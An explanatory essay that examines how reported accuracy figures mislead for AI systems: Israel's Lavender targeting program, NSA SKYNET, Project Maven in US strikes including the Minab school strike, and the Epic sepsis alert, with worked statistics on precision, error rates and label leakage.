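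Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher, argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the two accounts are compatible. In Elliott's view, the military is describing how it designed the tools and the targeting process, while the officers are describing how people used them under pressure. The military's statement is consistent with this reading. It sets out what directives require of analysts and, as Elliott points out, does not explicitly deny the 20-second check.

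### What the 90 percent measured

If the officers' account is right, the 90 percent is a precision figure, meaning the share of Lavender's flags that were correct. The staff sampled only people the program had already flagged, so they could not learn how many militants it had missed. Lavender could have found nearly all of Hamas's fighters or only a small fraction of them and still have had the same result.

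High precision is much harder to achieve here than high accuracy. If 90 percent of 37,000 flags were right, Lavender found 33,300 militants, or 1.4 percent of Gaza's population. In the screening example, where the base rate was about as low, a system with 90 percent accuracy had a precision of 8.3 percent. If Lavender had been 90 percent accurate in that sense, nearly nine in ten of the people on its list could have been civilians. To reach 90 percent precision, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 600 of the people who were not militants. Most of those people were women and children, and if Lavender ruled them out easily, the allowable rate among men would be several times higher. That is still a demanding standard for a program working from phone records and social connections, and a reason to ask how the staff decided which flags were right.

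At 90 percent precision, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there by mistake. That number is uncertain because the 90 percent figure comes from a sample of "several hundred" people. If the staff checked 300, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way at the 95 percent confidence level, and it would be smaller if they checked more.

| People checked | Share wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged among 37,000 |
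|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.6% to 13.4% | about 2,400 to 5,000 |
| 500 | 7.4% to 12.6% | about 2,700 to 4,700 |
| 900 | 8.0% to 12.0% | about 3,000 to 4,400 |

These are estimates of how many people the list wrongly included, not of deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on it.

The ranges are also valid only if the sample represents the list of 37,000, and it may not. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the number of people on the list changed constantly, depending on where the army set the threshold. On days when the army ran out of targets, it attacked people with lower scores. Suppose the staff drew their sample when the list held 20,000 names, 2,000 of them wrong. If the army then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, 30 percent of them wrongly, the list would contain 7,100 mistakes and its precision would be 81 percent. These numbers are invented, but people with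 lower scores should on average be less likely to be militants, or the score would be useless. If the staff instead sampled the list at its longest, the shorter versions probably had a precision above 90 percent.

The war may have made the scores less reliable. People familiar with the system told the Post that frequently changing address or phone number could raise a person's score. People fleeing bombardment often do both. One of Abraham's sources said that in war, Palestinians "change phones all the time" and lose them or give them to relatives. A check two weeks into the war would not have shown how the program performed after most of the population had moved.

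The standard for a correct flag is also unclear. Abraham first describes the 90 percent as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but later writes that the other 10 percent were not members of its military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants. The military describes lawful targets in its statement as members of an organised armed group or people taking a direct part in hostilities. If the staff checked only for affiliation with Hamas, they could have counted a flagged civil servant as correct. One source said the boundary was vague even in principle, and asked whether it covered someone who helps Hamas without a salary or used to belong to it.

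The staff who checked the sample presumably relied on Israeli intelligence too, perhaps including some of the data used to produce the scores. If so, they could have repeated some of the program's mistakes. Still, checking a random sample by hand is a sensible way to test such a system, and it gives better evidence than a developer's demonstration. Its weaknesses matter so much because of the decision the army reportedly based on it.

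Later writers have repeated the result without these qualifications. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) refers to Lavender's "10% identification error margin", and one of the officers spoke of a margin of error. This makes several thousand mistakes sound like slight imprecision, because in statistics a margin of error is the uncertainty around an estimate, such as the 3.4 points above. The 10 percent is the estimated share of the program's flags that were wrong.

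### Deaths and mistakes the figure left out

The check tested whether Lavender had identified a militant, not whether a strike killed him or who else it killed. An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten other people, usually women and children. If the air force destroyed 100 such houses and killed everyone inside, and Lavender was right about 90 of the flagged men, the dead would include 90 militants, 10 men flagged by mistake and 1,000 of their relatives and neighbours. Only the 10 misidentified men would count as errors in the 90 percent figure, although 1,010 of the dead were not militants.

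Leaving bystanders out of the accuracy figure is defensible, because the law treats their expected deaths separately from the target's identity and weighs them against the attack's military advantage. A measure of identification can't do that weighing. But according to the officers, the army applied a fixed limit on bystander deaths to all supposed junior militants instead of weighing each case. B. said the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made it hard to attack anyone whose family was home, and then rose again.

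The estimates of how many civilians were in a house were also crude. The last two parts of Abraham's article, which Green Social Thought reprinted, describe software that reduced the pre-war number of residents by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, the software counted a house of ten people as a house of five. Such a house might be empty, or it might hold several displaced families. One source said the army had bombed a house with several displaced families inside.

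Sometimes the target was not in the building when it was bombed. In one case, a source said, the army located a man at home at 8 p.m. and bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were inside. The sample would still count his case as a success if he was a militant. In *'NAZA'*, which introduces a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that the target was absent "in many cases" but give no number. The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* describes the film as one in which anonymous officers challenge official accounts and allege that civilian casualties were built into targeting decisions.

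There may be no count of these failures. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after an assassination whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said the army dropped these checks for junior militants to save time but kept them for senior ones. Without such checks, the army had no routine way to find out whether the 90 percent figure was wrong or outdated. Sylvia also found no indication that the military was using strike results to correct its models, although he thought the deaths would be fairly easy to verify from local reports and Israel's own surveillance.

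Lavender's training may have introduced another kind of error. A source who worked with the data science team said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when training the program, and included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Rescue work presumably affects how civil defence workers use their phones, so a program trained on them will flag other civilians with similar habits, as the source warned. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have marked these people as correct flags, and the training error would have raised the 90 percent figure.

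### Checking only that the target was a man

The officers said the army looked for women on the list because the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had none, so any woman on it had to be a mistake. An officer could often tell from a voice whether a target was a woman, which made the check quick and easy, and it would have caught some errors.

Listening for a male voice could not catch a man whom Lavender had wrongly flagged, because he would pass the check as easily as a militant would. The errors the sources described mostly concern such men, including a police officer, a militant's brother, and someone with the same name and nickname as an operative. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a target had passed his phone to someone else, perhaps a son, a brother or "just a random man". The check would not distinguish these men from the target either.

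The effect on precision would therefore be small. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 flags were wrong and 20 of those 100 were women. Removing the women would leave 900 correct flags out of 980, raising precision from 90 to about 92 percent. The 80 wrongly flagged men would remain on the list, now with an officer's approval. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

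By B.'s account, officers made fuller checks at first and stopped when they saw that the program was usually right. This resembles automation bias, but individual carelessness does not explain it well, because the officers describe the shorter check as the protocol. The shorter check also made later errors harder to notice, because an officer who only hears a male voice does not learn whether the man is a militant. However many targets he approves this way, he gains no evidence about the program's accuracy.

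### "Mistakes were treated statistically"

One source said of the army's attitude to these errors, "There was no 'zero-error' policy. Mistakes were treated statistically." He said that because there were so many targets, officers did not need to know that the machine was right about a particular person, and went ahead knowing that the results were fine statistically.

Factories use similar reasoning when they buy parts. A buyer inspects a few hundred screws from a large delivery and accepts all of it if few enough are faulty. The buyer then knows roughly how many faulty screws are in the delivery, but not which ones they are. This is sensible for screws because a bad one does little harm and whoever tries to use it will probably notice. If the only remaining check on a person on a target list is whether he is male, there is no comparable second inspection to catch a mistake.

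The source's remark also suggests a change in what counted as a mistake. Under the older procedure, an officer who listed the wrong man had failed at his task, and the evidence he had gathered would show where he went wrong. Under the procedure the sources describe, the army already expected 10 percent of the names to be wrong, so a list with too many wrong names would be unacceptable, but no single wrong name counted as anyone's failure. The experiments on stated accuracy did not test for this kind of change. The officers' testimony is more direct evidence of it, although it comes from a few people recalling decisions that others made.

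The 90 percent figure seems to have made an existing policy easier to carry out, by giving officers a reason to skip work that would have slowed it down. It probably did not create the demand for so many targets. By Elliott's count from Israeli announcements, the air force struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, well before the reported check. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites a newspaper account in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, about 48 hours into the war, asked why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000. B. recalled superiors shouting at his unit for more targets.

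Some officers defended the approach. One said that it was worth spending an intelligence officer's time on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target." The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked at the army's target centre and that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. By a rough calculation, 100 of them could have divided up 37,000 names and spent half an hour on each in 185 hours, or about 15 twelve-hour shifts. At five hours per name, the work would have taken about five months. The army could not have investigated everyone thoroughly in the opening weeks, but it had enough staff to do much more than listen for a male voice, if it was willing to attack fewer people at first.

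B. said in his defence that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He said that everyone there had lost people on October 7, and that the machine "did it coldly". His argument deserves to be taken seriously, because angry people make bad judgements and nobody has published an error rate for the officers who used to incriminate targets by hand. If they were wrong more than 10 percent of the time, replacing them with Lavender would have reduced the share of wrong names.

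But the argument supports only using a program to propose names, not the army's reported decision to stop checking them. If a strike needs both a high score and an officer's agreement, a grieving officer can't add anyone to the list. At worst, he approves everyone, which is what happened without the check. People in the same state of mind also chose the threshold and the number of civilians the army was prepared to kill, in an atmosphere that several of the officers described as vengeful.

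A former official told the Post that intelligence reports to the military's leadership did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. Some senior commanders who knew about Lavender's 10 percent error rate may therefore not have known which names it applied to, and so could not have allowed for it.

### The law on doubt and precautions

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilians, and to take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. Israel has not ratified the protocol, but Human Rights Watch notes that the duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take feasible precautions are also customary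 law, which binds even states that have not ratified the treaty.

Neither article gives a percentage, and the law does not require certainty. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that article 50 applied only to substantial doubt remaining after a commander had assessed the available information. An officer who has read a full intelligence file may also be only 90 percent sure. If it is lawful to act on that level of confidence, it is hard to see why acting on the same level from a tested program would be unlawful.

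The military's defenders rely on human review rather than an average. Elliott reports that the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan describe tools such as Lavender as "a very preliminary" part of the process. They say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations afterwards, and Mimran says they sometimes reject them. If they reviewed every target, the lawfulness of a strike depended on that review, and Lavender's error rate mattered little. Without it, an officer knew little more than Lavender's average accuracy about the person he was about to kill. The legal dispute is therefore largely about what people did in the target rooms.

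Elliott doubts that careful review was possible at the pace of the first days. The air force was striking about 36 targets an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time, which would leave each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former military lawyer with experience of thousands of such reviews, objected strongly in a reply beneath the article. He wrote that having a lawyer review every target is good practice but not always feasible in large-scale combat. He also objected to relying on anonymous sources, and thought it completely reasonable to conclude that the Israeli military had used technology to comply with the law and reduce harm. His point about lawyers is persuasive, since the protocol does not require one to approve every strike, but it does not answer the allegation that nobody else examined the evidence either.

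If the officers' account is true, the average does not determine whether there was doubt about a particular person under article 50. Suppose half the people on the list had a 2 percent chance of being civilians and the other half an 18 percent chance. The average would be 10 percent, but an officer would have far more reason to doubt a name from the second group. The scores and the intelligence behind them might have helped him tell the groups apart, but the sources say he did not have to look at the intelligence.

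The practice they describe is harder to reconcile with Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets. An error rate can help show how much doubt there is, but not whether anyone could feasibly have verified a particular target. The army reportedly continued to verify senior commanders individually, and one officer said that junior militants were not worth the effort. Feasibility depends on military circumstances, and a soldier under fire can't spend an hour on checks, but these men were at home with their families, and several sources said no military activity was taking place there. Human Rights Watch concludes that forces violated the laws of war if they acted on the tools' output without sufficient scrutiny or additional information and civilians were harmed as a result. It adds that scoring a whole population for suspicion reverses the presumption that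 people are civilians.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their paper on Lavender, international law researcher Woodcock and computer scientist Rehak (2026) similarly argue that using such software leads to systematic violations. Ben Daniel objects that the law examines attacks one at a time, which reveals almost nothing about the overall result when an army produces thousands of targets. His opinion piece accuses Israel of genocide and goes well beyond the evidence about the sample, but the arithmetic supports him on this narrower point. An officer considering a single name could reasonably think the man was probably a militant, but if the officers' account of what the army knew is right, whoever approved the whole list could be practically certain that it contained thousands of people who were not militants.

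## Target identification in the United States military

If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, the Israeli army at least checked a sample of the program's choices before relying on them. Much less is public about how often American targeting software is right. A leaked experiment gives a false alarm rate, officials and reporters have given scores for recognising objects in video, and the figures released during the 2026 war with Iran are mostly counts of targets.

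### A search for couriers in Pakistan

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Its *SKYNET* slides, which Edward Snowden leaked, describe an attempt to identify couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders by their phone use. Analysts knew that seven phones belonged to couriers, and they wanted to search about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan for other users with similar habits, such as frequent travel.

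To test the program, the analysts hid one courier's phone at a time, trained the program on the other six, and mixed the hidden phone with 100,000 random Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random phones. They then added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008 percent.

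| Method | Random phones wrongly flagged when half the couriers are missed | The same share of 55 million | Phones in the top 100 that the NSA was already monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.13 expected |
| Program trained on known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1 |
| Program with added examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 6 |

An official could truthfully have called the version with a 0.18 percent false alarm rate 99.8 percent accurate. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* applies that rate to all 55 million records and gets about 99,000 false positives. The records are phone identifiers, and one person may have several. If 1,000 of them belonged to couriers, the program would correctly flag 500 and wrongly flag about 99,000, for a precision of half a percent. At the lower false alarm rate, precision would be about 10 percent. The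 actual precision depends on the number of couriers, which nobody knew.

The miss rate is less reliable than the false alarm rate because it was calculated from only seven phones, so each one changes it by 14 percentage points. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball, who called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the program. When analysts added examples, they kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, which made the test easier if any of those phones were also test cases. One measure of how high the program ranked the hidden couriers got worse after the change, from about 1/10 to 1/14. The summary slide still lists it as about 1/10, beside the improved false alarm rate.

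The analysts stated the main trade-off, writing that false alarm rates were very low "if we’re allowed to miss half of them", and they called their findings preliminary. Nobody has established that the United States used SKYNET's output to choose drone strikes, despite what Privacy International's title suggests. As Popular Science points out, the slides may date from 2011 or 2012, and the NSA could have refined the method, dropped it or put it to use since then.

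### Recognising objects in drone video

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 with a narrower task, using software to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, because American drones recorded more than analysts could watch. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes a trial that December with video from a small drone. The software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and about 80 percent after just over a week and several updates. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the updates were needed because the new location differed from the training video. It might have more scrub, for example, or animals that did not appear in that video.

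What it means to be right 80 percent of the time depends on what is counted. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Maven, says the early software judged each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off. At 30 frames a second, a truck in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames. If the software labels it in 240 of them, it is 80 percent right by frame, but someone counting trucks would say it had found the truck.

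The figure may also leave out false positives. Special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. They later found some uses for it, and in one raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. A score of 80 percent is compatible with that error rate. If a video shows 100 vehicles and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and shadows, it has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but only 44 percent of its detections are correct.

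Figures reported in 2024 were lower. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The later tests may have been harder, so the software had not necessarily got worse since 2017. The percentages also don't measure how often the software or the analysts reported objects that weren't there, or how long the analysts took. Speed matters because the Pentagon built Maven to deal with video that nobody had time to watch.

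Unfamiliar terrain lowered the scores further. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems. People can also fool such software deliberately. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes a test in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree.

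### Counting targets in the war with Iran

The project's best-known product is now Maven Smart System, a platform from Palantir. It puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other data on one map, where a user can select a target, choose a weapon and order a strike. More recent public figures mostly describe its reach and speed. Harper (2026) reports more than 100,000 users (*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and Croxton (2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (*Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

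In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a tenfold increase over what was previously possible. It also cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the system matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that adding large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson explains that these models sped up the steps towards a decision but did not find targets in images.

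None of these figures is an error rate. CSIS says the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurement of either. AI's contribution is also uncertain, since Manson told Hendrix that the 1,000 strikes did not have to be the result of AI.

Volume can affect accuracy. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, told an interviewer that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. They could make fewer mistakes if they now spend the time they save on checking targets, but they could also use it to approve more targets. One officer in Manson's book describes agreeing with the software in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media reports that, by Manson's account, the ability to cross-check is eroding. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*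 (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September hearing in Washington where critics gave a similar warning.

More strikes can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose an older process produced 100 targets a day and 2 percent were wrong. A new process that halved the error rate but produced 1,000 targets a day would make ten mistakes instead of two. A commander who saw only the number of targets would not know about the extra mistakes. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, reminded Manson that the department had put too much faith in numbers before, when it treated enemy body counts as a measure of progress.

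### The strike on a school in Minab

In late February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. According to Crootof, it killed at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls. US investigators think American forces were likely responsible.

*The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, explains what went wrong with the records. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in an intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the New York Times found that the imagery they used was seven years old. The database dates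 from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

Target vetting, a separate and optional check, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It remains unclear whether anyone requested it for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Shanahan, now retired, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

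Less is known about AI's part in the strike. Central Command, which ran the campaign, has acknowledged using AI tools, and Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that it used Claude through Maven Smart System. This does not establish that any software proposed the school as a target, moved it up a list or showed an officer its outdated entry. Crootof, writing in April, treated AI's involvement as unconfirmed. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but this general comment on the technology is not evidence of how the US military chose the building. The failures that investigators found could have led to the same strike without AI, and could also have misled an AI system that drew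 on the same database.

A better object-recognition score would not have revealed the problem, because testers produce such a score by comparing the software's labels with what a person sees in the same images. Software that labelled the school "building" would be scored as correct, but that label does not show whether children studied there, and neither could an image taken before the change of use. If the testers used the official database as their reference standard, they would also score "naval facility" as correct. The strike would also be added to the number of targets struck.

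A 2019 attack in Syria shows the same gap between recognising an object and knowing who or what it is. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) tells the story of Barakat, a farm labourer who lost an arm in the attack. He said that friends were driving him home from work at an olive press, and two of them died. The US military rejected his claim. Even if he is right, a test of object recognition would count Maven's detection of the vehicle as a success.

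AI might still help prevent mistakes of the kind made in Minab. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare the military's records with public services like Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The useful measure of that software would be how many outdated records it catches, which is unrelated to how well it recognises trucks.

### Judging people and machines together

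The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has argued that autonomous weapons could identify targets more accurately than soldiers, who are subject to bias, anger and fear. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that armies rarely use people and machines separately. People choose the training data, label it and approve the output, while the software shapes what they see and how long they have to decide. Bo therefore wants accuracy and failure rates to cover people and machines together. She adds that militaries publish no good statistics on human targeting errors for comparison, and that states do not agree on how much error is tolerable.

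The 2024 scores for Maven and the Army's analysts show why the combination matters. Suppose these scores mean that Maven finds 60 percent of real vehicles and analysts find 84 percent. Suppose also that analysts recognise 84 percent of the vehicles Maven shows them, and that their mistakes are unrelated to Maven's.

| Arrangement | Real vehicles found |
|---|---|
| Analysts check only what Maven flags | 50% |
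| Analysts accept everything Maven flags | 60% |
| Analysts search alone | 84% |
| Maven and the analysts both search everything, and either can report a vehicle | 94% |

In practice, the software and the analysts probably miss some of the same well-hidden vehicles, so 94 percent is optimistic. The arrangements also differ in how many false positives they let through, and analysts who accept everything the software flags would catch none of them. Depending on the arrangement, the same software and people could find anywhere from half of the vehicles to nearly all, and a commander could not predict the result from either score alone.

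Counting the harm afterwards is the obvious way to judge the whole process. The monitoring group Airwars has done this for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays Airwars' figures from Shabibi's article. Airwars recorded 64 strikes attributed to US forces and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

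This is good evidence against any simple claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, but poor evidence that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which changed the rules for strikes there. The operators had also disconnected the software at first. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

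The Somali figures suggest the main reply to Bo, that a combined failure rate can't locate a fault. A high rate might come from poor image recognition, rushed reviewers, looser rules or an old database, and each needs a different fix, so engineers still have to test the parts separately. Bo does not really dispute this, since she says militaries must train and test AI for both false positives and false negatives. A combined rate could also make it easier to treat mistakes statistically, as one of the Lavender sources put it, with no particular person or program responsible for any of them. Bo worries about responsibility being spread so thinly that nobody is accountable.

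Testing the parts can also show what better software might achieve. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Better recognition might have prevented some of those cases, but probably few of the others. One Maven team member even argued that ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Checking that claim would require knowing how Maven would have labelled the video.

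The Pentagon can count civilian harm after strikes when it is required to. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report required by Congress in which the department accepted responsibility for killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025. To turn such counts into failure rates, the department would also have to publish how many strikes it carried out. To compare strikes with and without AI, it would have to record which ones used AI.

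### What commanders have to be told

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Manson told Hendrix in April 2026 that this differs from military leaders' frequent promise that there will always be a human in the loop, and that she thinks it implies something more like supervision. When she studied Maven Smart System in 2023 and 2024, people had a role at six points in the decision process. Computers were replacing them at three, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor.

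The directive requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. It also requires training and doctrine that help commanders and operators understand a system's capabilities and limits. It sets no maximum error rate, and it does not require anyone to tell commanders the measured false positive rate, the miss rate or the age of the records behind a target. An accuracy score and a general warning about unfamiliar terrain could arguably satisfy it.

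The military has reason not to set one number for every weapon. Officials told Manson that it would accept more risk from an algorithm at sea, where a miss would hit water, than in a city, where it would hit civilians. That difference is a reason to give commanders error rates measured in conditions like the ones they face, not to leave the rates out.

It is also debatable whether the directive covers Maven Smart System, because the directive governs weapon systems and Maven proposes targets that people then approve. General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it was a weapons system. The CSIS analysts describe Maven as a software platform.

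Other parts of the department used to study how mistakes happen. Under a 2022 plan, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to work on reducing civilian harm. Crootof reports that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon scrapped those policies, eliminated the jobs and closed the institutions, which leaves fewer people whose job is to warn commanders about errors that a recognition score does not measure.

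## The Epic sepsis alert in hospitals

Outsiders can check a hospital's warning system more easily than an army's, because a patient's records usually show within days what the illness was. Researchers have done this several times for the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert that hundreds of American hospitals have installed. Using one hospital's records, one team calculated AUROCs for the model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.87, depending on which of the model's scores the team counted.

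Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body's response damages its organs. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and at least 350,000 adults die in hospital or leave for hospice care, according to Halamka and Cerrato (2022), in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 percent rise in mortality. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* says an hour's delay can reduce survival by 8 percent. Doctors can miss sepsis because its early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses. Hospital managers have another reason to want a warning system, because federal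 agencies judge hospitals on sepsis.

### The developer's figure

More than half of American hospitals and health systems use Epic's electronic health records. In 2018 the company released its sepsis model, which uses the data in each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

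At least one buyer used that figure to test the model. *Alert to Action* describes how Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, tried the model for six months on its own patients outside critical care. The AUROC there was no worse than in Epic's larger population, so Ochsner went ahead with a pilot. But matching the developer's AUROC is reassuring only if the developer measured the right thing. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write that health systems commonly install such tools without any validation of their own.

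The figure's meaning also changed as it spread. Tech Brew (2021) reported that, according to Epic, the algorithm could accurately flag sepsis 76 percent of the time. But an AUROC of 0.76 measures only how well the model ranks patients. A hospital manager who read this report could reasonably have expected the alert to catch three-quarters of sepsis cases, or three-quarters of its alerts to be right.

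### The 2021 test at Michigan

In June 2021, a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, testing it on patients from outside the institutions that supplied its development data. The team examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. It identified sepsis using clinical criteria, not billing codes alone, and excluded scores from after a patient had met those criteria.

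The Epic model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it produced alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of the total. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, of which the model detected 843 and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33 percent. Its precision was 12 percent, since 843 of the 6,971 stays with alerts involved sepsis.

| For every 1,000 admissions | Patients |
|---|---|
| Develop sepsis | 66 |
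| Trigger an alert | 181 |
| Trigger an alert and develop sepsis | 22 |
| Trigger an alert but do not develop sepsis | 159 |
| Develop sepsis without triggering an alert | 44 |
| Trigger an alert, develop sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics | 5 |

In the strict sense, the model was about 80 percent accurate, against 93 percent for an alert that never went off.

The last row matters most, because doctors were already treating most of the 22 patients the model correctly flagged. Across the whole study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports this as 7 percent of the patients clinicians had missed. It is 7 percent of all the patients with sepsis, so the model must have flagged a higher share of the missed cases.

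Epic cited the same 183 patients in its defence, saying that the model would probably have identified them in real use. This is a fair point, since they amount to about four patients a week at one hospital, and faster treatment might have saved some of them. But staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of these patients, and the study could not show whether an alert would have changed anyone's treatment.

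### Scores from after doctors had acted

A sepsis model can achieve high accuracy without giving doctors new information. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics, and those orders go into the record that the model uses. The model's risk score then rises because doctors already suspect sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the data used to predict it.

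*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the Epic model's performance came from such scores. The study used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 4.9 percent of which involved sepsis. It took each patient's highest score and recalculated the results with progressively earlier cut-offs.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
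|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 | not given | 8.0% |
| Before an order for blood cultures | 0.53 | not given | 5.9% |
| Before any of these orders, or one for antibiotics or lactate | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the strictest cut-off, 5 percent of alerts were right, the same rate a hospital would get by picking patients at random. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Even the second row therefore gives the model credit for many patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

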